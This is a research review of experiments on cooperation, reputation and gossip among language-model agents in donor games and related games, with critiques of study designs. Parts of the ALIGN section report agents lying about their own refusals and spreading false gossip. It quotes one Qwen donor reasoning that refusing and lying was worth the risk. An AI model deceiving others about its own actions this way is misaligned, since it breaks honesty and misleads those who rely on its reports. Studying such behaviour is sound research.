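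Under all four norms, the agent should therefore refuse Gita, even though she refused a refuser. A researcher who treats her like Cara will mistake the agent's refusal of her for evidence against simple standing. This mistake is easier to make when the chain of refusals is longer. Vallinder and Hughes showed their agents chains of up to three acts. They expressed donations as percentages, so the agent also has to decide whether giving 50% counts as helping.

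One solution is to make Ana's victim someone who is good under every norm, such as a newcomer or someone who has only helped good people. Another is to state the reputation outright, as Pires and colleagues did. Stating it removes the ambiguity, but then we can't see whether the agent would have formed that opinion itself.

### Other reasons to help or refuse

An agent's choices may depend on features of the prompt unrelated to reputation. Wealth is a particular problem because Cara and Ana kept their points when they refused, while Dan and Eva gave some away, so the refusers will be richer if everyone started equal. An agent that prefers to help the poor would help Dan and Eva and refuse Cara and Ana, as an image scorer would, and the controls would not reveal the difference. Vallinder and Hughes's prompts do state the recipient's current resources.

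In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested how much such details matter by putting language models in societies of eight, divided into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. The agents shared out points for ten rounds, then made one-off choices in conditions that differed in only one respect. Without any history, 11 of 15 OpenAI models gave the poorer of two strangers 1.1 to 2.1 more points out of ten. Once the agents had a shared history, the recipient's wealth made almost no difference in 12 of the models. That is reassuring, but these were not donation games. Researchers can easily avoid the problem by giving all four recipients the same wealth.

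The wording and stakes of the task had larger effects. When agents divided ten points between two others and could keep none, a group label alone typically produced about 6 points of favouritism in the models that responded strongly to it. When they could keep points for themselves, favouritism fell to about 2 points. A test of helping should therefore require agents to give up something of their own to help. In GPT-4.1 mini, the shared history added 3.8 points of favouritism under the original wording and none when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose.

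An agent's stated strategy can also determine the result. In the sample prompt from Vallinder and Hughes, the agent's strategy is to give more in response to generosity and less in response to "untrustworthiness". Its donation then depends partly on how well it follows that strategy and on whether it considers a justified refusal untrustworthy.

Agents may also copy what they have seen others do. In Chen's live games, GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies and seemed to ignore group membership. But after Chen showed it a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, it gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. When the history showed its own group favouring the other, it gave the other group 6.7 points more. An agent that has seen others refuse to help Cara might copy them even if it has no norm about justified refusals. The prompt should therefore describe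 what Cara did but not how others treated her afterwards.

This result is also a reason to script the test recipients instead of waiting for them to appear, because a society where everyone helps has nobody like Cara.

Finally, an agent may help Ana in order to protect its own reputation. Many of the Zurich students helped others for this reason when their scores were public. Keeping the test choices private removes that motive.

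### Judging by one norm and donating by another

All these inferences assume that the agent helps the people it considers good. Tateishi and Imada's participants sometimes preferred to give to the person they had rated lower, so this assumption needs testing too. An agent also might not do what it approves of in others. For example, it might approve of Cara's refusal but help Ana when it meets her.

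In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) examined why this match might matter. They call a norm consistent with an action rule if it judges people good exactly when they do what the rule prescribes, provided their partners also follow the rule. They tested all 1,048,576 pairings of 16 action rules with 65,536 assessment norms in several kinds of two-player game. With error rates of 2%, a group of 1,024 pairings stood out as both highly cooperative and highly stable, and all of them were consistent.

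Only two of the leading eight, stern judging and consistent standing (L2), meet this definition. Simple standing does not, because its followers refuse to help bad people but approve of others who do. Despite this leniency, simple standing is stable in the donation game under Peña and colleagues' assumptions, which include public reputations and very rare errors. But unconditional helpers can invade it in some stag hunts, games in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. A norm cannot direct help only to its own followers if it gives users of another strategy equally good reputations.

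A difference between an agent's verdicts and its own choices can therefore be part of its norm rather than hypocrisy or a mistake. Under this definition, the verdicts that many language models gave are also ambiguous. An agent that always helps, and judges others by the same standard, will approve of all help and condemn all refusals, just as an image scorer does. Asking the agent to donate to Ana tells the two apart, because only the image scorer refuses her.

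A full test would ask the same model to judge each of the four recipients and to decide on a donation to each. It would also put the model in the position of Cara and Dan, who had to decide whether to help someone bad. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) similarly asks a model separate questions about reporting someone, namely whether it is right, whether people do it, and whether the model itself would. But even the last answer is only a stated intention, whereas a donation uses up points.

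Questions about norms should go to separate copies of the agent, because asking them can change behaviour. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), populations of 12 agents played a public goods game in groups of four, where each agent could contribute up to ten points per round. After each round, agents in some populations had to state what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. Contributions rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points in all four models tested. The agents saw their earlier answers when they next chose, so the questions may have worked partly as reminders.

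Those answers partly predicted the agents' later behavior, though better in some models than in others. On average, an agent raised its next contribution by about 0.2 points for each point its last one fell short of what it had called acceptable. This relation was strong in Mistral 7B (0.66) and absent in GPT-4o mini (0.01).

Models also predict their own behaviour imperfectly. The 24 models in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) chose the altruistic option 66% of the time and overestimated their own altruism by 12 percentage points on average. Chen found a larger gap in one test of group loyalty. After another group had mistreated theirs, no GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra agents said they would leave, but all of them left when Chen let them give up three of their ten points to do so. Both results are reasons to measure agents' verdicts on donors separately from their donations, although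 neither test compared the two.

### Asking agents to state the norm

Agents entering an established society may have to learn its norm from how members treat each other. As these newcomers learn, a researcher could ask them what they think the norm is, instead of inferring their beliefs only from their choices.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer norms they could not have known beforehand. A newcomer moves around a small grid, such as a café, with tasks to complete. The other agents follow a hidden, arbitrary rule, for example about which door to use, and a red X marks anyone who breaks it. At each of 200 steps, the newcomer states what it thinks the rule is. It then has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

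Claude Opus 5 did this in 55% of the tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 91%, so its main difficulty was working out the rule rather than following it. Another language model scored how well the agents' stated beliefs matched the true rule. The stronger models' beliefs quickly became more accurate during the first 50 steps, then mostly stopped improving, although the agents were still breaking rules.

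The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the hypothesis that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It kept this hypothesis through 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it, and revised it only after receiving a penalty itself.

If agents learn reputation norms in the same way, a newcomer would learn little from watching Cara keep her good reputation. It might have to refuse someone and lose help as a result before discovering which refusals the society excuses. But a model's stated beliefs are harder to interpret for reputation norms than for NormGym's arbitrary rules, because the model may have read about simple standing in training. It could then describe the norm correctly without having learned it from the society or using it to decide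 whom to help.

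## Donor games played by language models over generations

The Vallinder and Hughes prompts described near the beginning are part of a larger experiment on cultural evolution, in which newcomers copy and adapt the strategies of successful predecessors. The experiment tests whether a population of language models with no agreed norm can develop indirect reciprocity this way.

In each run, 12 agents using the same model played a 12-round game every generation, alternating between donor and recipient. Each agent started with 10 units, and recipients got double what donors gave. The six richest agents survived into the next generation, and six newcomers replaced the rest. The newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores and were told to modify this advice to create their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes did five runs of ten generations each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash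 and GPT-4o, all since superseded. Because recipients in the last round have an advantage, they played each generation's game twice with the roles swapped and ranked agents by their average score.

They also report that no agent faced the same partner twice, which can't be literally true. Each agent played 12 rounds, and because everyone alternated roles, it could meet only the six agents whose role was the opposite of its own. Pairs must therefore have met about twice, perhaps once in each role. Even so, there was little room for direct reciprocity, because the prompt showed a donor only the recipient's latest donation and the chain of donations behind it. A donor would learn how the recipient had treated it only if the two had met in the previous round.

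The highest possible average is 30,720 units, which agents reach by always giving everything. In the first round, each donor gives away all 10 units, and each recipient receives 20 and has 30, so the average is 15. The roles then swap, and the agents with 30 units give them all away. Their recipients receive 60, which raises the average to 30. The average doubles in every later round, and after the twelfth, half the agents hold 61,440 units each and the rest hold nothing.

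Since gains compound, final resources exaggerate differences in generosity. The table shows the average if every donor always gives the same share.

| Share given each time | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

### Results for the three models

Claude's average resources rose over the generations, Gemini's showed no reliable trend, and GPT-4o's fell in all five runs. In the published version, Vallinder and Hughes plot the runs on scales that go up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. By the calculation above, these limits correspond to steady donations of about 80%, 55% and 20%. The models' donation rates therefore differed much less than their final resources.

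In the best run of each model, the average donation rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. These are probably relative changes, since nine increases of 4.35% would take a donation of 54% to about 79%, which is consistent with Claude's final resources. Typical runs did worse, particularly for Gemini, where cooperation grew in several runs and then fell sharply.

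Claude's success also depended on how a run began. In the three runs where cooperation grew, agents gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the first generation. In the two where it failed, they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society that starts below some threshold will end in mutual refusal. Five runs are weak evidence for a threshold, since the three most generous starts would be the three successes one time in ten by chance alone. The averages also cover all 12 rounds of the first generation, so they partly reflect how agents responded to each other as well as their initial generosity. Vallinder and Hughes charted ten more Claude runs but did not report the first-generation donations needed to test the idea.

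The results were similar when each unit given was worth 1.5 or 3 units to the recipient, although Claude's rise was weaker when donors saw only one past donation.

In another version, donors could punish recipients by spending some of their own units to take away twice as many. Claude's average rose further, though it used this option in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini punished in 14.29% of encounters and its average fell sharply, while GPT-4o punished in 1.65% and its average changed little.

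### The norm inside the evolved strategies

Every agent wrote down its strategy, so we can check which norm it followed. One first-generation Claude agent, for example, starts by giving 40%. After that, it gives the average of the three donations it can see (the recipient's last donation and the two before it in the chain), but never less than 10% or more than 70%.

One Claude strategy from the tenth generation opens by donating 62%. After that, it takes a weighted average of the recipient's last donation (76%), the next one in the chain (19%) and the third (5%), then adds 19 percentage points, up to a cap of 89%. Recipients who gave less than 24% get a separate, lower amount, which is 25% for those who gave nothing. GPT-4o's strategies also became more complicated, but in the examples the opening donation fell from 20% in the first generation to 6% or 1% in the tenth.

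Vallinder and Hughes showed a chain of donations because it is the least information that would let a norm of justified refusal emerge. They describe Claude's agents as using second-order information to punish free riders. The tenth-generation strategy uses that information, but in the opposite direction from justified refusal.

Suppose everyone follows this strategy and gives 89%, except for one agent who never gives. A donor who meets the refuser gives 25%, as the strategy requires. When that donor is next a recipient, it receives 0.76 × 25 + 0.19 × 0 + 0.05 × 89 + 19, or about 42%, under the formula. If the donor had given 25% to a generous agent instead, it would receive about 59%. If it had ignored the strategy and given the refuser 89%, it would receive the full 89%.

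An agent that withholds help from a free rider therefore does worse than one that withholds it from a cooperator. This combines the main weakness of image scoring with a penalty for having dealt with a stingy partner, similar to the one under shunning. The other published tenth-generation Claude strategies also give positive weight to the partner's donation, and no published strategy from any model explicitly excuses a refusal. Claude's agents cooperated at high levels without any sign of the norms that theorists consider most stable, perhaps because few of them ever had a reason to refuse anyone.

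### Reciprocity or generous newcomers?

Donations can rise over generations because generous agents survive more often, or because new agents tend to revise any advice they read to be more generous. Only the first explanation requires the population to reward helping. Vallinder and Hughes consider both explanations and note that Claude started out more generous than GPT-4o.

Vallinder and Hughes compared the generosity of agents that survived with that of agents that did not. In Claude's best run, the survivors were more generous in six of the ten generations. This is little better than chance, and Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak. In GPT-4o's best run, the survivors were more generous in only two generations.

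The evidence for generous newcomers is also informal. Claude's newcomers often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's often gave less. Vallinder and Hughes propose measuring this tendency properly by comparing newcomers' strategies against a fixed background population.

An even simpler control is to choose the survivors at random. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used one in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, partly because the donor-game experiment had lacked it. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answered arithmetic problems, and a model rewrote successful agents' prompts to create replacements for bankrupt ones. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When agents were removed and copied at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%.

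The second rise was not statistically significant across ten runs, and the random version replaced agents more than twice as fast. Still, the second rise was estimated to be half as large as the rise under selection. If rewriting alone can change arithmetic accuracy that much, it could plausibly explain a good part of Claude's growing generosity.

### When ranking rewards withholding help

Selection by final resources favours the agents that keep and receive the most. Suppose 11 agents always give half of what they hold, whoever the recipient is, and one never gives. Averaged over the two games, the refuser finishes with about 490 units and the others with about 220, so the refuser survives and newcomers read its advice.

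Reciprocity can reverse this, but only if donors respond strongly enough. Because donations double in value, an agent that gives one percentage point more gains only if an equally rich donor gives it more than half a point extra in return. Under the first-generation Claude strategy, the donor gives only a third of a point extra. If the other 11 agents cut their donations to the refuser from a half to a third of their resources, as that strategy implies, the refuser still finishes ahead, with about 350 units to their 230.

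Under the tenth-generation strategy, which returns about three quarters of a point, refusing no longer pays. If the others give 89% to each other and 25% to the refuser, the refuser finishes with about 3,300 units and they average about 5,400. (This leaves out the penalty for donors who turn the refuser away, which would make everyone poorer.)

These examples suggest that Claude's populations developed a form of reciprocity that protects generous agents. They also make it unlikely that selection produced the early increases, because strategies like the first-generation example still rewarded giving less at that stage. Generous newcomers are a better explanation for those increases. This might also be why the starting point mattered, but Vallinder and Hughes print too few strategies to be sure.

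### Does the hidden last round matter?

Zhu and colleagues' objection to finite games applies only to players who know the number of rounds. These agents knew that there would be a final round but not when, so for them the game resembles one that continues with some probability. Since c/b is one half, helping can then be an equilibrium if the probability of another round is at least one half.

The evolved strategies also show no sign of reasoning backwards from the final round. One Claude strategy raises its donations every three rounds until round 15, although the game lasts only 12. Another calls for giving 7 percentage points more in the last 14% of rounds, when a self-interested player would give nothing.

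The objection still has some force because selection acts on what agents earn, whether or not they know the rules. The prompt included the round number, so a strategy that happened to stop giving in round 12 would have an advantage and could spread. Ten generations may have been too few for such a strategy to appear.

Whether a known ending would have changed the result probably depends on the model. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played repeated games, with the number of rounds stated in the prompt. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. In cooperation games of this length, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated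 more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. A known last round would therefore threaten cooperation among Gemini 3 agents much more than among these Claude models.

### Newer models and the old ranking

In 2024, Claude cooperated most, followed by Gemini and then GPT. Later studies relevant to this ranking use newer models but also change the game, so none directly replicates it.

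Affonso found the same order among the larger models of early 2026. Anthropic's four frontier models cooperated 69% to 72% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash 57% and GPT-5.4 48%. But the order depends on which of each company's models are compared. Google's earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated only 8% of the time. Among OpenAI's smallest models, the rate fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, and Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated only about 40% of the time.

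Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, got a different ranking of models by adding selection. Models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Populations of 12 agents, four of each kind, then evolved until only one kind was left. Averaged over three styles of prompt, the cooperative kind won 56% of the time with GPT-5.4 Mini, 48% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 45% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 42% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

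Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that OpenAI's position has reversed since the donor-game study, which suggests that the generation of the model matters as well as the company. The game matters too, because the older GPT-4o was already level with Claude in the prisoner's dilemma, although it did far worse in the donor game. When Richard Willis's group ran the same prisoner's dilemma test on the older models in 2025, the cooperative kind won 46% of the time with GPT-4o and 47% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prisoner's dilemma also tests direct reciprocity, since the same two players can meet for many rounds.

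The old ranking is therefore best read as a result about three models in one game. It does not reliably show how current models from the same companies would treat strangers with a reputation.

### Mixed populations and other ways to select

Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that real populations will contain different models. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and either a selfish or a collective instruction. Users tended to copy others who earned more. Agents could not build reputations, because each saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round.

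After 2,000 generations of a public goods game in groups of four, 40% of users had the collective instruction, and the population achieved 65% of the possible welfare. In groups of 64, the figures were 11% and 4%. Small groups do better because a few of them consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn more than selfish users in other groups. Willis and colleagues suggest that reputation could help larger groups but did not test this.

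*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that selection can favour different models depending on whom an agent is compared with. In its game, six players contribute to a common pool over ten rounds, and if the pool misses its target, they may all lose their savings. Within a group, whoever contributes least keeps most, whether or not the group succeeds. When the population was a single group, selection therefore favoured the model that contributed least. But when groups were formed at random from a population of 30, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, as long as the risk of loss was moderate or high.

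The donor-game populations resemble the single group, since all 12 agents play together and compete for the same six places. But a donor can withhold help from one particular agent, whereas a common pool benefits everyone who shares it. Reputation has to support cooperation in the donor game, as comparison between groups does in the larger population. Cooperation would probably do better in a donor game with several separate populations whose members competed for survival across all of them.

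Huynh and colleagues also give a reason for caution about cooperation among copies of one model. Four of their five models contributed even when there was no risk of loss and contributing could only cost them money. Such agents look cooperative together, but they contribute regardless of what others do.

Other studies changed the selection rule. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of agents shared a natural resource. Altruistic groups did best in a harsh environment, while groups that were half altruistic and half selfish did best in a rich one. Muralidharan and colleagues let agents rate each other and used the ratings to form new groups. Agents that contributed less got worse ratings and lost access to good groups, as intended. This can protect cooperators, but the low-rated agents hardly raised their contributions in response.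 Discussion within the group affected contributions much more.

### How closely model populations resemble people

None of these experiments had a human comparison group playing over generations. The nearest substitute is *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026), which used 9,115 runs to compare 12 open-weight models with published human results in five kinds of game. The games included a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, but not the donation game.

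The models resembled people mainly at the start. In the public goods game, eight of the 11 models with usable results contributed amounts in the first round that were close enough to people's to count as equivalent. By the end of the game, no model's contributions were that close, and no model cooperated at human rates in the prisoner's dilemma. In generational experiments, each generation builds on how the last one finished, so a realistic opening donation is weak evidence that a population will develop as a human one would.

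Rewording a prompt without changing its information usually had little effect (8 of 71 comparisons showed a shift), though listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Changes to the prompt's content had an effect about half the time. Vallinder and Hughes used one set of prompts for all three models and did not search widely for alternatives, so their ranking of the models may partly reflect how well that wording suited each one.

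Bin Tareaf also found a case where agents appeared to develop a convention together but mostly shared a preference before they interacted. Twenty-four copies of one model met in pairs and tried to settle on one name from a list of ten. They agreed quickly, with little sign of negotiation. When each agent saw the list in a different order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long for seven of the eight models and became unreliable for the eighth.

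Claude's donations raise the same question, because 12 copies of a model may share a leaning towards generosity as easily as a preference for a name. The benchmark covers only models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so its figures may not hold for the largest systems. Researchers could still easily apply its method to the donor game by changing the order of options, the wording and the payoffs, then checking whether the same norm evolves.

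## Gossip among language-model agents

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, donors saw an accurate record of what the recipient had done. But agents that meet as strangers may have to rely on what others tell them. Zhu and colleagues built the Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network (ALIGN) to test whether self-interested language models will help strangers they know about only through gossip.

### How gossip reaches the next donor

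In ALIGN's donation game, only the recipient sees whether the donor helps. The recipient then picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a public message about the donor in fewer than 150 words. The message goes into a permanent log, which is the audience's only source of information about what happened.

Suppose John helps Kate, and Kate praises him. When Luke later becomes a donor and meets John, Luke's prompt contains the whole log, his memory of his own earlier rounds, and both players' current points. Luke can find Kate's message in the log before he decides whether to help John. John then writes a message about Luke. After each round, both agents write a short reflection on how to earn more, which they can see in later rounds.

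The instructions call each agent self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and tell it to maximise its own long-run points. Zhu and colleagues note that this goal includes no instruction to cooperate or track reputations. However, other parts of the prompt draw attention to reputation. The rules mention that future agents may act on past messages, and the gossip instructions tell recipients to use the log to judge whether the donor is trustworthy.

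### Cooperation with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. In each run, nine copies of the same model played together, with b = 5 and c = 1. They ran each model five times at temperature zero, with a different random seed each time.

In the "infinite horizon" version, agents were told in the prompt that rounds would continue indefinitely, but play stopped after 36 rounds, when every pair had met once and each agent had been the donor four times. In the finite version, they were told that there would be exactly 36 rounds. The two games therefore differed only in what the agents believed about the ending. An attentive agent might have doubted the first prompt, because nine players can't continue forever if no pair meets twice.

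The table shows how often donors helped. The discount factor γ was 0.99 unless the table gives another value.

| Model | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Known last round, gossip | Endless, gossip, γ = 0.5 | Endless, gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 90% | 27% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 62% | 50% |
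| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 1% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 65% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 97% | 1% |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models when the game seemed endless. Six of them never helped without it.

The averages for Gemini and Qwen combine very different runs. Their standard errors were 22 and 24 percentage points, about as large as they can be with five runs, so some runs must have ended in almost universal help and others in almost universal refusal. This fits the theory, in which both outcomes are equilibria when gossip is available. The first few rounds may decide which one a group reaches. In one example, a Gemini donor refused because there was no history yet and it saw no future reward for helping.

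### Do the models follow the incentives?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cooperate only when it benefits them. They classify the last four models in the table as reasoning models. With these payoffs, the threshold for helping is γ = 0.2, so self-interested agents should refuse to help when γ is 0.1.

DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini fit this prediction very well. Qwen fits it too, although it cooperated less at higher values of γ. Kimi does not, because it still helped 52% of the time at γ = 0.1. GPT-4o Mini, one of the four chat models, almost always helped in every game with gossip, so its cooperation is poor evidence that it was calculating the value of a good reputation.

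The clearest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3.1 with its thinking mode on and with it off. With thinking off, the model still helped 27% of the time at γ = 0.1, but both versions never helped when they knew which round was last. Thinking therefore brought the model closer to the theory only at γ = 0.1.

The prompts in the main runs also contained a hint about game theory. For endless games, the hint was to check whether departing from the strategy once would benefit the agent. For finite games, it was to start from the last round and reason backwards, which leads directly to every agent refusing. The models that refused may therefore have been following reasoning they would not have thought of without the hint.

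When Zhu and colleagues removed the hint from the endless game, DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini cooperated 100% of the time. Gemini rose to 91%, while Llama fell to 58% and Kimi to 46%. So gossip can sustain cooperation without the hint. But Zhu and colleagues did not report the same test with a known last round, so it is unclear how many models would have worked out without the hint that they should refuse to cooperate.

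Without the reflections, Kimi and Qwen stopped helping altogether, but the other six models helped at least 97% of the time.

(Without gossip and with a known last round, seven models never helped. The 23% that the paper reports for GPT-4o Mini is probably a copying error, since the same row of figures appears for another game and doesn't match the donation game's payoffs.)

The effect of gossip also varied between games. In a two-way donation game with five agents, Llama cooperated only 17% of the time with gossip. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 91% of the time without gossip and 95% with it. DeepSeek Reasoner's cooperation rate again rose from 0% without gossip to 100% with it.

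Zhu and colleagues also tested a market in which six sellers chose the quality of their goods and six buyers posted reviews. Reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99% with DeepSeek Reasoner, but only from 82% to 83% with o4-mini. These results show that gossip can support honest trade, but they are weaker evidence of indirect reciprocity because buyers expect a better product from a well-reviewed seller.

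### An agent that never helps

High cooperation shows that agents at least behave as if they care about their own reputations, but not that they would refuse to cooperate with an agent that has a bad one.

Zhu and colleagues therefore added an agent that always refused to help and never posted messages. The others helped it less as the game went on. No donor could meet it as a recipient twice, so the most likely reason is reports from the agents it had refused. This is ALIGN's best evidence that donors act on the reputations of others.

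The planted player in the human experiment by Milinski and his colleagues served the same purpose, but also showed how people judged those who refused to give to it. ALIGN's planted agent can't show this because only recipients report donors' choices, and the planted agent stays silent. The other agents never hear that a donor refused it, so donors can refuse without risking a bad report, whichever norm the others follow.

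The messages about other donors don't show which norm the models follow either. Most models praised donors who helped. Reasoning models mostly criticised donors who refused, while chat models mostly made neutral comments about them. This pattern is consistent with image scoring, but Zhu and colleagues did not separate refusals of good recipients from refusals of bad ones. Under their design, a justified refusal is also unlikely to be reported fairly, because the only witness is the agent that was refused.

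### Liars and false accusations

In another test, two attackers always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Since the attackers gave nothing away, the ordinary agents could earn more only by receiving help much more often, so donors must have distinguished between the two groups despite the lies. The earnings don't show how much help the ordinary agents lost because of false criticism.

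Zhu and colleagues suggest that capable agents compare public reports with their own experience. No pair meets twice, so Luke can't check a report about a new partner this way. But if John has already helped him, an attacker's claim that John never helps gives Luke a reason to distrust the attacker's other messages. Ignoring reports from agents with bad records also protects donors who refuse to help those agents, which fixes the flaw in the proof about gossip.

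Ordinary agents sometimes made false reports too. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when that donor had just refused. A Qwen agent received help from a donor named Jack but wrote that he had refused, and advised others not to help him. Neither recipient gained from its false report, so these may have been mistakes rather than attempts to deceive, but the false report about Jack stayed on his record permanently. In a summary for general readers, Zhu and colleagues say that safeguards are needed against false gossip and unfair exclusion.

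The researchers also let donors report on themselves. Recipients still published their own messages, so a donor who lied risked being contradicted. The table shows the results for an endless game with γ = 0.99.

| Model | Donors helped | Donors reported truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 15% |
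| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 22% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 97% |

Llama made false reports as often as it refused to help, which is what we would expect if it always claimed to have helped. Gemini refused 29% of the time but made false reports only 10% of the time, so it must have admitted most of its refusals. DeepSeek Reasoner's perfect honesty is less informative because it always helped and so never had a refusal to hide.

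Zhu and colleagues describe cooperation as robust for most models, but letting agents report on themselves seems to have sharply reduced it in three. Helping fell from 94% under ordinary gossip to 15% in Llama, from 73% to 22% in Kimi and from 69% to zero in Qwen. One Qwen donor expected the recipient to contradict its lie, but reasoned that future donors might not know whom to believe, so refusing to help and lying about it was worth the risk.

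### RepuNet

ALIGN's agents can't choose their partners. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), by Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes RepuNet, a system that lets agents use reputations to decide whom to deal with. (This is a different team from the Ren and colleagues who trained agents on a grid.) RepuNet also keeps reputations private and lets agents decide whether to gossip.

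After an encounter, a RepuNet agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation, with a score from −1 to 1. It also describes and scores its own reputation as it thinks others see it. It then decides whether to form or keep a tie with the partner. A tie makes the partner available for future encounters.

The agent also decides whether to gossip about the encounter, and chooses a listener. The listener summarises the message and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much of the earlier gossip seemed unreliable. The listener then updates its opinion of the absent agent and may cut its tie with that agent. It can't form a tie with an agent it knows only through gossip.

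RepuNet has no fixed formula for judging behaviour, but its designers supplied part of the assessment norm by prompting the agents to consider trustworthiness, competence and willingness to help others.

Ren and colleagues tested groups of 20 GPT-4o Mini agents in three scenarios:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, it earned nothing and the other earned 5.
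- In a programme based on the Californian electricity experiment, agents decided whether to accept some inconvenience to reduce energy use.
- In an investment game, a trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepted, the money doubled, and the trustee could keep or break the agreement.

The next table gives the average share of cooperative outcomes over the last five rounds of five runs.

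| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. Removing reputations lowered it far more. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% without reputations, but this happened only when they removed gossip as well. In a repeat of the prisoner's dilemma with two other models, cooperation was 95% with RepuNet for both models. Without RepuNet, it was 10% for Qwen3 Plus and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

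In the version of RepuNet without gossip, agents form opinions of others only from their own encounters. Acting on those opinions is direct reciprocity, even though the prompt calls the stored opinion a reputation. Ties add partner choice, since agents that behave badly lose future partners. This version reached 90% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without any information from third parties, so RepuNet's main results are not good evidence of indirect reciprocity.

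Scoring themselves may also have encouraged agents to behave well, regardless of how others treated them. Ren and colleagues did not test self-reputation and peer reputation separately. They also did not test the effect of gossip when agents could not choose their partners.

A sentiment classifier for tweets rated about 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario as positive. Ren and colleagues conclude that language models, unlike people, prefer sharing positive gossip. But most agents in this scenario eventually joined the programme, so there was more good behaviour than bad to talk about. A better test would compare how often agents gossip after good and bad encounters.

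### Did RepuNet start with altruists?

Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet relies on altruistic agents placed in the population from the start. The agent descriptions, which Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) printed in a longer version of their paper, confirm this. In each scenario, ten of the 20 agents are self-interested and the rest are altruistic or community-minded. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the prompt tells half the agents that they often choose strategies that "promote trust and shared success".

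However, altruists alone can't explain the result. The control groups began with the same mix of characters, but cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 9%, so most of the altruists must have stopped cooperating. With RepuNet, cooperation reached 93%. If all 20 agents made the same number of choices, the self-interested half must have cooperated at least 86% of the time. The figure could be lower if agents with bad reputations lost their partners and played less.

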